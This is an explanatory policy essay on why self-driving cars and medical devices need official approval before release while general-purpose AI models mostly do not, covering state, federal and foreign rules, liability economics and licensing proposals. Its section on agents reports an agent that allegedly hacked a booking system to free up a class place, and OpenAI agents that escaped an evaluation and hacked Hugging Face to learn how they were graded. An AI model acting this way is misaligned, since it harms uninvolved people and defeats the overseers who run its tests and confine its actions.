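# Why self-driving cars and medical devices need official approval before release and general-purpose AI models mostly do not

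## Which AI products need official approval before release

Prior approval rules forbid a company from releasing or operating a product until a public authority agrees. Governments have long required this approval for new drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors. Many now require it for some AI products, chiefly self-driving cars and software that helps treat patients. They have mostly not required it for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of tasks and which companies release without a single stated use.

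Suppose three companies want to launch in California. The one that runs driverless taxis has the longest wait. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes what it must do before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. To carry passengers for a fare, it also needs a permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

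Another company makes an app that calculates insulin doses. US law counts the app as a medical device because the company offers it for treating a disease, so the company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. The FDA oversees the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, including software. It sorts them into three classes by risk and requires more review before sale for the riskier classes. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

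The last company has a general chatbot. If its model is among the largest, the company must publish a report on it by the day of release. Otherwise it can just launch the service. Until June 2026 no American company needed a public authority's agreement to release such a chatbot, and most still do not.

### Five forms of control

Full prior approval puts the burden of proof on the company. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict dangerous AI, calls this "approval regulation". A company must show through testing and analysis that its product is safe, and it cannot sell the product until regulators approve it. The study uses three American agencies as models. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aircraft and then, separately, the right to manufacture copies of it. The FDA follows a new drug from laboratory work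 through clinical trials to a formal review, and continues to monitor it after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permission to build a reactor and another to run it.

A permit to operate is prior approval for a particular place or under stated conditions, and the authority can later narrow or revoke it. For automated vehicles, it makes sense to base the conditions on the operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and hours the makers designed the vehicle to drive in. California's new rules let officials limit a company's fleet size, location or speed, or keep its cars off the road in certain weather, without suspending the whole service.

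Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard and starts selling it. The standard is still binding, but the authority acts only after sales begin, through investigations, recalls and fines.

Notification and disclosure rules are looser still. They require the maker to file or publish certain documents, or to report certain events. An authority can punish the maker for a missing or false document, but it does not decide whether the product is safe enough to release.

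The loosest approach relies on liability alone, the duty to pay for harm after it happens. Makers don't have to file anything in advance, and the prospect of a lawsuit is supposed to make them careful. Most ordinary software has always been treated this way.

These names describe legal form, which can be a poor guide to strictness. Strictness also depends on what the authority checks before it agrees. On paper, a permit granted on the applicant's word is stricter than self-certification, but in practice it is not much stricter. Texas has a permit rather like this for driverless vehicles, and New York will soon have a filing rule for AI developers that looks like a licence at first sight.

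### The American split over vehicles

For cars, the United States uses self-certification at the federal level, and some states also require permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says that, unlike regulators in "many other nations", it does no "pre-market permitting". Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Those standards cover a fairly small part of a vehicle. Everything else falls under a general rule that a vehicle may not present an unreasonable risk to safety.

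More advanced automated driving systems still have no standardized method of safety evaluation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has worked on eleven rules for automated vehicles since 2018 and finished one, which adapts crash-protection standards to vehicles that drive themselves. As of March 2026, a 2020 proposal to define and measure the safety of the driving system itself had not moved past the agency's analysis of public comments.

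So NHTSA regulates mainly by responding to what happens on the road. Since 2021, manufacturers have had to report crashes in which automation was in use at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. NHTSA can then open an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months, and can require a recall. A software recall may only require a download. In December 2023, after one such investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

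The only federal approval for self-driving cars concerns hardware. Many of the safety standards assume a human driver with a steering wheel and pedals. A manufacturer that wants to leave these out must petition NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026 the agency had granted one, to the delivery-vehicle company Nuro, and was considering another from the robotaxi company Zoox. Most driverless taxis keep their steering wheels and comply with the existing standards, so they don't need federal approval to operate without a driver.

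States have a role because they license drivers. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the District of Columbia's transport department, describes the traditional division, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and equipment and states regulate drivers, insurance and conduct on the road. Software that drives is both equipment and driver, so it falls under both federal and state regulation. A state permit for a driverless fleet is probably best understood as the equivalent of a driving licence.

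States can regulate how self-driving cars drive partly because of a gap in federal law. Where a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not set a different one, but no federal standard yet covers how well software drives. Future NHTSA standards might override some state rules, according to the Congressional Research Service, and several bills in Congress would limit those rules directly.

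By February 2026, 43 states had passed some law on automated vehicles, but having such a law does not mean that a state examines a vehicle before it carries anyone. Texas, for example, sets few conditions for approval. Since 28 May 2026, a company running driverless vehicles commercially there has needed a state authorization. The Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what the company must do to get one. It must acknowledge a written statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law, carry a recording device and insurance, and can bring themselves to a safe state if the driving system fails. It must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for dealing with emergency crews. The authorization costs nothing and never expires, and the application requires no minimum test mileage or safety case. Individually owned vehicles in personal use do not need an authorization.

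Texas has mainly gained the power to act after it authorizes a vehicle. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorization when a vehicle's operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury, after giving the company time to correct the problem. It has also opened a process for public complaints, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). These powers add to federal recalls because the state can stop one fleet on its own roads without proving a vehicle defect to NHTSA. But Texas officials have only the company's own assurances when they grant an authorization, while California officials have test mileage and a safety case. The District of Columbia is stricter than either state and did not allow automated vehicles to operate without a driver as of July 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's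 *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

### Vehicles in Europe, Britain and China

In the European Union, a car maker needs type approval before it sells a new model. A national authority checks the design against common rules, and its certificate is valid in every member state. EU rules from 2022 extend this to automated driving systems, though individual countries still control where driverless vehicles may run. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to have government authorization confirming that they can drive themselves safely and lawfully. It also requires a licensed operator when nobody on board is in charge. The government plans to introduce the full scheme in 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services before then. China combines national approval of vehicle models with permits from individual cities.

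Wu and Liu (2021), in *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape*, describe their start-up's attempts to run small automated vehicles on three continents. One European city took more than seven months to process their application. The first three months went to technical specifications and the rest to over 40 driving scenarios, including a backup plan for rain, even though the city is dry. The resulting permit lasted a month. In China in 2017, test permits hardly existed, and companies tested their vehicles on highways and country roads without them. The company's approval in California did not count towards its application in Indiana. This is one company's account, and the rules have changed a good deal since, but approval still depends on where a company applies.

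### What general-purpose models owe

The EU's AI Act imposes the broadest set of duties on providers of general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the largest models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission that they have such a model, but they can release it without waiting for a reply. The Commission can later demand that they restrict or withdraw it.

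One part of the Act comes closer to prior approval. It requires a conformity assessment before "high-risk" systems can be sold, though for many systems the maker does this assessment itself. High-risk systems are those intended for listed purposes such as hiring or policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside products, through an amending law called the AI Omnibus that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. In the meantime, a medical device still needs approval under the EU's older device law.

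In the United States, the written duties come from two states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer of such a model to publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize their risk assessments in the report on each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological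 weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

This falls well short of approval. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so a company can publish the report and the model together, before any official could read the report. The developer also chooses its own risk thresholds. It breaks the law if it ignores its framework or misdescribes the risk, but the law sets no maximum level of risk for release. After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

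Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act close to the Californian law. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will then have to provide much the same documents as in California, but they will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

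Neither state's law requires an official to evaluate and approve a model before its release, though one clause in New York's resembles a licensing rule. According to the text on the New York State Senate website, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The items the statute lists for this statement are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, which a company with an alarming model could supply as easily as any other.

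As of December 2026 the rules for the three products compare as follows.

| Product | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Federal self-certification; permits in some states | Type approval, plus national or local permission to operate | Pilot permits now; vehicle authorization and operator licence planned for 2027 | National approval of vehicle models, plus city permits |
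| Insulin-dosing app | FDA clearance or approval | Certificate from a notified body | Certificate from an approved body, plus registration | Registration with the medical products regulator |
| General-purpose chatbot | State disclosure law; federal agreement for some frontier models since June 2026 | Documents, risk evaluation and incident reports | No approval; voluntary testing | Security assessment and filing before public launch |

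The notified and approved bodies that certify medical devices in Europe and Britain are mostly private assessors designated by governments, so official approval there is indirect. China differs from other countries on chatbots because its filing rules work in practice much like prior approval.

Since June 2026, American companies have waited for the federal government's agreement before releasing some of their most capable AI models, although Congress has passed no law creating a licence for them. Companies can still release less capable chatbots without permission.

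## The view that approval follows the risk

In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona (Marchant 2020). The pedestrian had not bought anything from Uber or agreed to take part in its tests. Defenders of the current rules think that prior approval exists for risks like this and that chatbots mostly don't pose them. A chatbot can give terrible advice, but someone usually has to read it and act on it before anyone gets hurt. That person can ask a doctor, look for a second source or ignore the advice. A pedestrian in front of a moving car has only a second or two to react, and correcting the car's error afterwards can't undo the harm.

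Consent matters as well as speed. People who distrust robotaxis can refuse to ride in them, and the lost fares give the company a reason to improve. That pressure doesn't protect pedestrians, who pay no fares and can avoid the risk only by staying off the streets. Officials who examine a driverless fleet are in effect deciding for pedestrians whether the risk is acceptable.

Medical devices fit this argument less neatly, because patients generally agree to use them. But most patients cannot tell whether an app has calculated the right insulin dose, and a large overdose can kill within hours. Chatbots don't fit perfectly either, because some of their users are children or people in crisis, who may struggle to check what they read.

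### Rules for uses instead of models

Another argument for this view is that a general-purpose model is more like a component than a finished product. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), IBM's chief privacy and trust officer compared AI to a wrench for a US Senate subcommittee. A wrench can help assemble a desk or build an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes differ because people use them differently, and neither set of rules is based on the wrench.

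Montgomery asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI that get stricter as the risk rises. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face few requirements. Companies using AI for higher-risk purposes, such as credit decisions, would have to assess its effects, including any bias, and attest that they had done so. Even for the riskiest uses, this is closer to self-certification than to prior approval. Montgomery also wanted some requirements for models themselves, chiefly that developers disclose how they built them and what data they used. In an article for The Hill, she opposed a new AI agency, arguing that existing bodies such as the Federal Railroad Administration already understand their industries. IBM had a commercial interest in these proposals because it builds models and sells them to businesses.

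The position still has supporters. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) says his default is to use existing laws to govern applications within each industry.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the idea a more technical basis in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful web page. The email may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should click a link. The harmful part is the linked page, which is not shown to the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences belong mainly at the receiving end, in email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

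If they are right, an official who examines a model before release has nothing very definite to approve. An insulin app has a stated use, so an examiner can ask whether it calculates doses accurately enough for people with diabetes, but has no equivalent question to ask about a model that writes emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, such as training models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also limit their claim mostly to deliberate misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either don't help. This seems right, and it weakens the argument against examining models at all, but it does less to show that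 an examination could settle whether a model is safe to release.

The two have since widened the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they described AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policy changes. Their May 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, opposes giving governments ongoing authority to decide which models companies may release. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts activity before harm occurs, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

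These tests help explain why someone might accept driving permits and reject model licences. A driving permit is precautionary, but it restricts the company whose cars would do the damage, usually under a law passed by a legislature. A rule that held back a chatbot because criminals might misuse it would restrict the developer instead of the criminals. If the rule came by executive order, it would also bypass Congress. Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to all weaker measures, and they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention. But they expect rivals and open-weight models to catch up within months, so they would focus mostly on resilience, such as better computer security for hospitals and closer screening of synthetic biology orders.

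### When liability is enough

Without prior approval, the main legal check on a chatbot's maker is liability. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four conditions that determine whether liability is likely to be enough or regulation is needed.

Whether liability or prior approval is the better way to control a risk depends partly on who knows more about it. A company that expects to pay for harm will weigh precautions against their cost on its own, so liability works well when the company understands the risk better than officials do. Liability fails if the company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they can't tell who hurt them. Administrative cost also matters. Lawsuits cost money mainly when something has gone wrong, whereas an approval system has to examine safe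 products too.

A firm's ability to pay can greatly affect how much care it takes. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and $500,000 of extra care would cut that chance to 0.1%. The care would prevent an expected $900,000 of harm (0.9% of $100 million), so society should want the firm to take it. But a firm with $10 million in assets can't lose more than $10 million, however large the court's award. The care is worth only $90,000 to that firm (0.9% of $10 million), so on purely financial grounds it will skip the care.

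With these numbers, a firm needs about $56 million in assets before the care pays for itself. Even a much richer firm would skip the care if the chance that victims successfully sue is below about 56%. The two problems also compound. A firm with $70 million in assets and a 70% chance of having to pay would value the care at $441,000 and skip it, though it would take the care if it faced only one of these problems.

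A regulator could require the care, but only if its figures were roughly right. An official who thought the care would cut the chance of harm only to 0.6% would value it at $400,000 and wouldn't require it. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. So his theory doesn't support using only regulation for cars and only lawsuits for software.

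### Three firms under Shavell's conditions

Liability works better for robotaxi firms than the argument from bystanders might suggest. A crash has a time, a place and an identifiable vehicle, so victims know whom to sue. After the Tempe death, the pedestrian's relatives sued Uber, which quickly settled, according to Marchant. Large companies can pay for a single crash, and a state can require smaller ones to carry insurance, as Texas does. It also isn't clear that officials know more than the company, since they still lack a standard method for judging how safely software drives.

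The economic case for driving permits therefore seems fairly weak, except perhaps where one software fault could affect a whole fleet at once. Cost is a minor obstacle, because there are few companies to examine and each wants to drive in particular places. The case for permits probably rests more on the moral claim that money does not make up for killing someone who never accepted the risk.

Shavell's conditions favour approval more clearly for medical devices. Because patients are often already ill, it is hard to prove that a device made them worse, and many injuries may never lead to a suit. A small maker may be unable to pay damages if a faulty product reaches thousands of people. Officials can learn a good deal before sale because they can use the device's stated use to decide what evidence to request. Examining every device is expensive, but each examination has a limited scope. Shavell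 thought that activities posing significant health hazards should face direct constraints.

The chatbot firm is a mixed case. Its strongest argument against prior approval is that regulators don't know enough. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. But it also assumes that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, and it recommends that regulators oversee developers closely while building up expertise. Governments' lack of knowledge is a reason to delay detailed rules, but they can reduce it.

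Another argument against requiring approval is the administrative work, since nobody could examine every use of a general model. Officials would have less work if they checked only for a few severe dangers in the handful of most capable models.

The other two conditions count against relying on lawsuits. A user who was harmed in conversation may have a transcript to show a court, but someone who loses money to a phishing email has little chance of finding out which model wrote it. Even if they found out, it's unclear who should pay. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody has a good understanding of how to divide liability for misuse. The largest developers could pay most ordinary claims, but a start-up could not pay for the kind of billion-dollar disaster that California's disclosure law addresses, and a large enough disaster would exceed any company's assets.

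### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Families had sued it over the deaths of teenagers who used the service. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported on the chief executive's court declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes the figures. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. The company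 says legal costs contributed, but with these finances it might well have failed without any lawsuits, so its bankruptcy is poor evidence that liability drives dangerous products off the market.

The bankruptcy is better evidence about Character.AI's ability to pay than about how the suits will fare, which the court documents that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not address. The company had more than $50 million in debt and entered bankruptcy with a $20 million offer from Disney as the starting bid, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Any family with an unpaid claim may have to share the proceeds of a sale with other creditors.

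It is harder to say whether the threat of lawsuits was too weak when it mattered. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, so it had plenty to lose when it made early decisions about its product. By 2026 it resembled the firm with $10 million in the example above, for which a large award has the same effect as a ruinous one.

Supporters of the current rules could answer that this calls for insurance, not approval. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes how compulsory insurance for AI developers could guarantee victims some minimum compensation, as compulsory car insurance does. Insurers could also charge careful developers less, which would restore some of the incentive to be careful that a nearly insolvent company lacks. Insurance would deal with much of the problem that Character.AI illustrates if insurers can estimate the risk, but it would not help when nobody can trace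 the harm to a developer.

### Agents that act without a check

The main objection to this view is that it assumes a person stands between the software and the harm. Software agents act by themselves, often with no such person involved. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The harm was trivial and easy to reverse, but the person who lost the place, like a pedestrian near a self-driving car, had agreed to nothing and had no chance to check what the software was doing.

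More serious incidents followed the same pattern. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the case at length. The phishing argument doesn't apply well to this case, because an agent that carries out an attack itself has much more information about what it is doing than a model that writes one email and can't see the criminal's web page.

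Rules on how AI is used would have helped little, because the agents had no customers and no commercial use. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models behind this and similar incidents had not yet been released to the public. They want policymakers to oversee how companies develop and test AI. The same fact also counts against relying on approval before release, since a company would normally run its tests before asking for approval.

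Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their position somewhat in response. They now say they paid too little attention to risks during development, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. But they think known security methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they still prefer fixing specific dangers to restricting AI in general. They want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) continue to put resilience at the centre of a wider set of defences.

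How well liability would work for agents depends partly on its form. According to an article in Lawfare, existing law on negligence and defective products can handle agents with some targeted adjustments. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, so a court has to decide whether something like the $500,000 of care in the example was reasonable. Courts may know even less about this than regulators do. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm however careful it had been, so the developer would judge which precautions are worthwhile. But strict liability would still depend on victims being able to trace the harm to the developer and on the developer being able to pay.

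The original view still partly holds for agents, because their danger depends on what people let them do. The same model might prepare payments for a clerk to approve, or send the money itself without that check. A rule based on uses could treat the two differently, but a customer may be able to switch from one to the other by changing a setting long after the model's release.

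## The view that general-purpose models should need approval too

Supporters of prior approval for general-purpose models think governments have not required it mainly because the models are new. Congress has sometimes required approval for a kind of product only after one killed people. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing the most capable models, compares them with drugs in the 1930s. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, then shipped 633 crates of it, mainly to treat children with strep throat. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

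This history explains how models could have ended up without an approval requirement by accident, but it doesn't show that they need one. Most products have never needed approval. Supporters of a requirement also have to show that waiting for a disaster would be a worse mistake with models than with ordinary goods.

### Why a recall may come too late

A general-purpose model's ability to reach many people quickly is, by itself, a fairly weak argument for requiring approval. An AI company can release a model to millions of people in a day, so a dangerous flaw may reach all of them before anyone reports it. But a company that runs the model on its own computers can also withdraw it from everyone in a day. Recalling a physical product is much slower. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine.

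The argument is much stronger for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, neither the developer nor the government can get every copy back.

Suppose one model in a hundred has a flaw that would eventually cause $20 billion of damage, and a review before release would catch half of these flaws. For an open-weight model, which the developer can't withdraw once it is released, the review prevents an expected $100 million of damage (0.5% of $20 billion). If the developer could withdraw the model after a tenth of the damage, the review would prevent only $10 million. A delay that cost the public $50 million in lost benefits would therefore be worth accepting for the open-weight model but not for the one that can be withdrawn.

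The risk of catastrophic misuse makes general-purpose models more like self-driving cars and medical devices. If someone used a hosted model to help make a dangerous pathogen, most of the harm might follow from a single conversation, and withdrawing the model afterwards would achieve little. *Certified Safe* adds that the public bears most of this risk while developers collect most of the rewards.

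Some proposals would require permission before training, partly because a model can be stolen as soon as it exists, so a rule that applies only at release may come too late. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards.

### From an FDA for algorithms to licences for training

These proposals are older than ChatGPT. The lawyer Andrew Tutt made the comparison with drug regulation in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The idea of requiring approval gained prominent supporters in 2023, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate that his company supported licensing requirements based on risk assessments before release. Jason Matheny, who led the think tank RAND, told senators that "we need a licensing regime" and that models should have guarantees of security before companies deploy them.

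In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law that would have required developers to get a licence. To qualify, they would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The law would have licensed companies largely on their practices, which is a little different from deciding whether each model is safe.

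In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for developing models as well as for deploying them. One of their worries was that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what a model can do until after building it.

OpenAI's support for licensing is weak evidence that licensing would work, because large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than their smaller rivals. *Certified Safe* accepts that approval might be too burdensome for small firms and quotes Anderljung and colleagues' suggestion that subsidies could limit these firms' costs.

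### How one approval system would work

*Certified Safe* adapts the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft designs. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A company would need the agency's agreement at several points between planning a model and releasing it.

The company first reports how much computing it plans to use for training. Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations continue through the approval process, although the agency could add smaller ones with unusual designs. No model had crossed that threshold in 2024. As methods improve, a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models, which *Certified Safe* lists as a major challenge. It notes that on one widely used test, a model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021 despite having one-fortieth as many parameters.

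Next, the company applies for permission to train. It describes the model's design, training data and planned release, and gives a timetable. It must show that its safety measures are in place and that its data centres are secure enough for a model as valuable as the one it expects to build. It also has to predict, with a margin of error, how the model will perform at set points during training. A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts judges the application. If the board can't verify that the predictions are reasonable, it is unlikely to let training begin.

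During training, the company tests the unfinished model at each of those points. It must revise its predictions if the results fall outside the expected range, and the board can pause training if the model is improving far faster than planned. This gives companies a reason to predict accurately, because predicting too little progress risks a pause and predicting too much means paying for security they don't need.

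Meanwhile the agency draws up a list of requirements for release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. The list can change as the model develops. For instance, if tests suggest that the model will be able to browse the internet by itself, the agency might require it to follow website owners' instructions about which pages software may visit.

When training ends, the company runs the experiments and argues that the results satisfy every requirement. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, ideally without telling the company in advance which ones. If the board can't confirm that the model meets a requirement, it can ask for more evidence or decide that the model fails. The company can then alter the model and repeat many of the tests, or propose a narrower release in which that requirement doesn't apply.

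If the board is satisfied, it issues a document setting out where and how the company may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The company must keep testing the model and reporting incidents, and the agency can suspend or revoke the approval.

This design partly answers the objection that approval before release would not have covered the models in the Hugging Face attack, which were unreleased. Officials would have reviewed OpenAI's safety measures before training, and any dangerous experiments would have had to run in a protected environment. But to prevent the attack, officials would still have had to find a weakness in that environment that OpenAI had missed.

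### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell questioned how well drug approval would work for AI, because it depends on a defined product, an agreed outcome to measure and a credible threat of refusal.

A drug company seeks approval for a particular substance, at a stated dose, for a stated condition. A model is harder to specify because its developer may retrain it every few weeks, and other companies can make it more capable by building software around it. *Certified Safe* proposes approving one version of a model for one kind of release, and repeating some of the tests when the developer changes it. This seems workable for a model that stays on the developer's computers. It works much less well for an open-weight model, because anyone can alter it after approval and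 would have no reason to tell the agency.

The lack of an agreed outcome to measure is probably the bigger problem. A drug trial can count how many patients recover or die. Aircraft rules can be just as definite: a two-engine airliner, for example, must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway on take-off. Nobody has a comparable figure for how unlikely a model must be to help a terrorist. *Certified Safe* cites Carpenter and Ezell on the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements, but does not offer such a list.

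Supporters reply that regulators could start with broad principles. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", which regulators could replace with specific tests as they learn more. They assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that the largest developers can cope with the uncertainty. Specific rules also go out of date and encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality.

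This is a good answer for a regulator that supervises companies, but less convincing for one that must approve or refuse a product. If the agency refused a model under such a broad principle, the company could reasonably ask what would have counted as safe, and the agency might not know. Supporters could answer that requiring approval would produce the missing knowledge, since companies would have to develop better tests to get their models to market. That is plausible, but the first few decisions would still rest largely on judgement.

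Companies run expensive trials partly because they believe the FDA might reject their drugs, so a credible threat of refusal matters. Even the FDA had little power to refuse at first. The 1938 law gave it only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

Some AI proposals would give officials less power than the FDA had in 1938. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would make developers submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, for instance because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model anyway.

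*Certified Safe* would give its agency a veto, and starting the review before training probably makes it easier to refuse approval. A company that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will fight hard to release it, and politicians may worry about falling behind other countries. Less is lost if officials refuse a plan, but they know less at that stage because they have only the company's predictions to go on.

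### The bills in Congress

Four recent bills would give the federal government more control over advanced AI. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Two bipartisan House bills followed on 23 July 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the *FRONTIER Act*, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* came from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September 2026.

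The first three would not make companies wait for an official to agree that a model is safe. The Sanders and Casar bill comes closest to doing so.

| Bill | Main duty before release | When officials could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Join a federal testing programme and hand over requested materials | If the developer does not cooperate |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a report by the day of release; large developers also register | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
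| AI Kill Switch Act | None specific to release; companies must be able to shut their systems down | After a serious incident |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Wait until a new agency has rules and a way to review models | During the pause, and permanently for superintelligence |

The Risk Evaluation Act would require testing and disclosure, but not approval. It would forbid a developer to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer takes part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supplies what the department requests, which may include the model's weights. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. The programme would send the developer a report on the model's risks, but nothing in the bill would prevent the developer from releasing the model even if the report was alarming. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*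 (2025), a favourable analysis from a research institute worried about extinction risk from AI, also describes the bill as a requirement to disclose information. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until the model met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill contains no such criteria.

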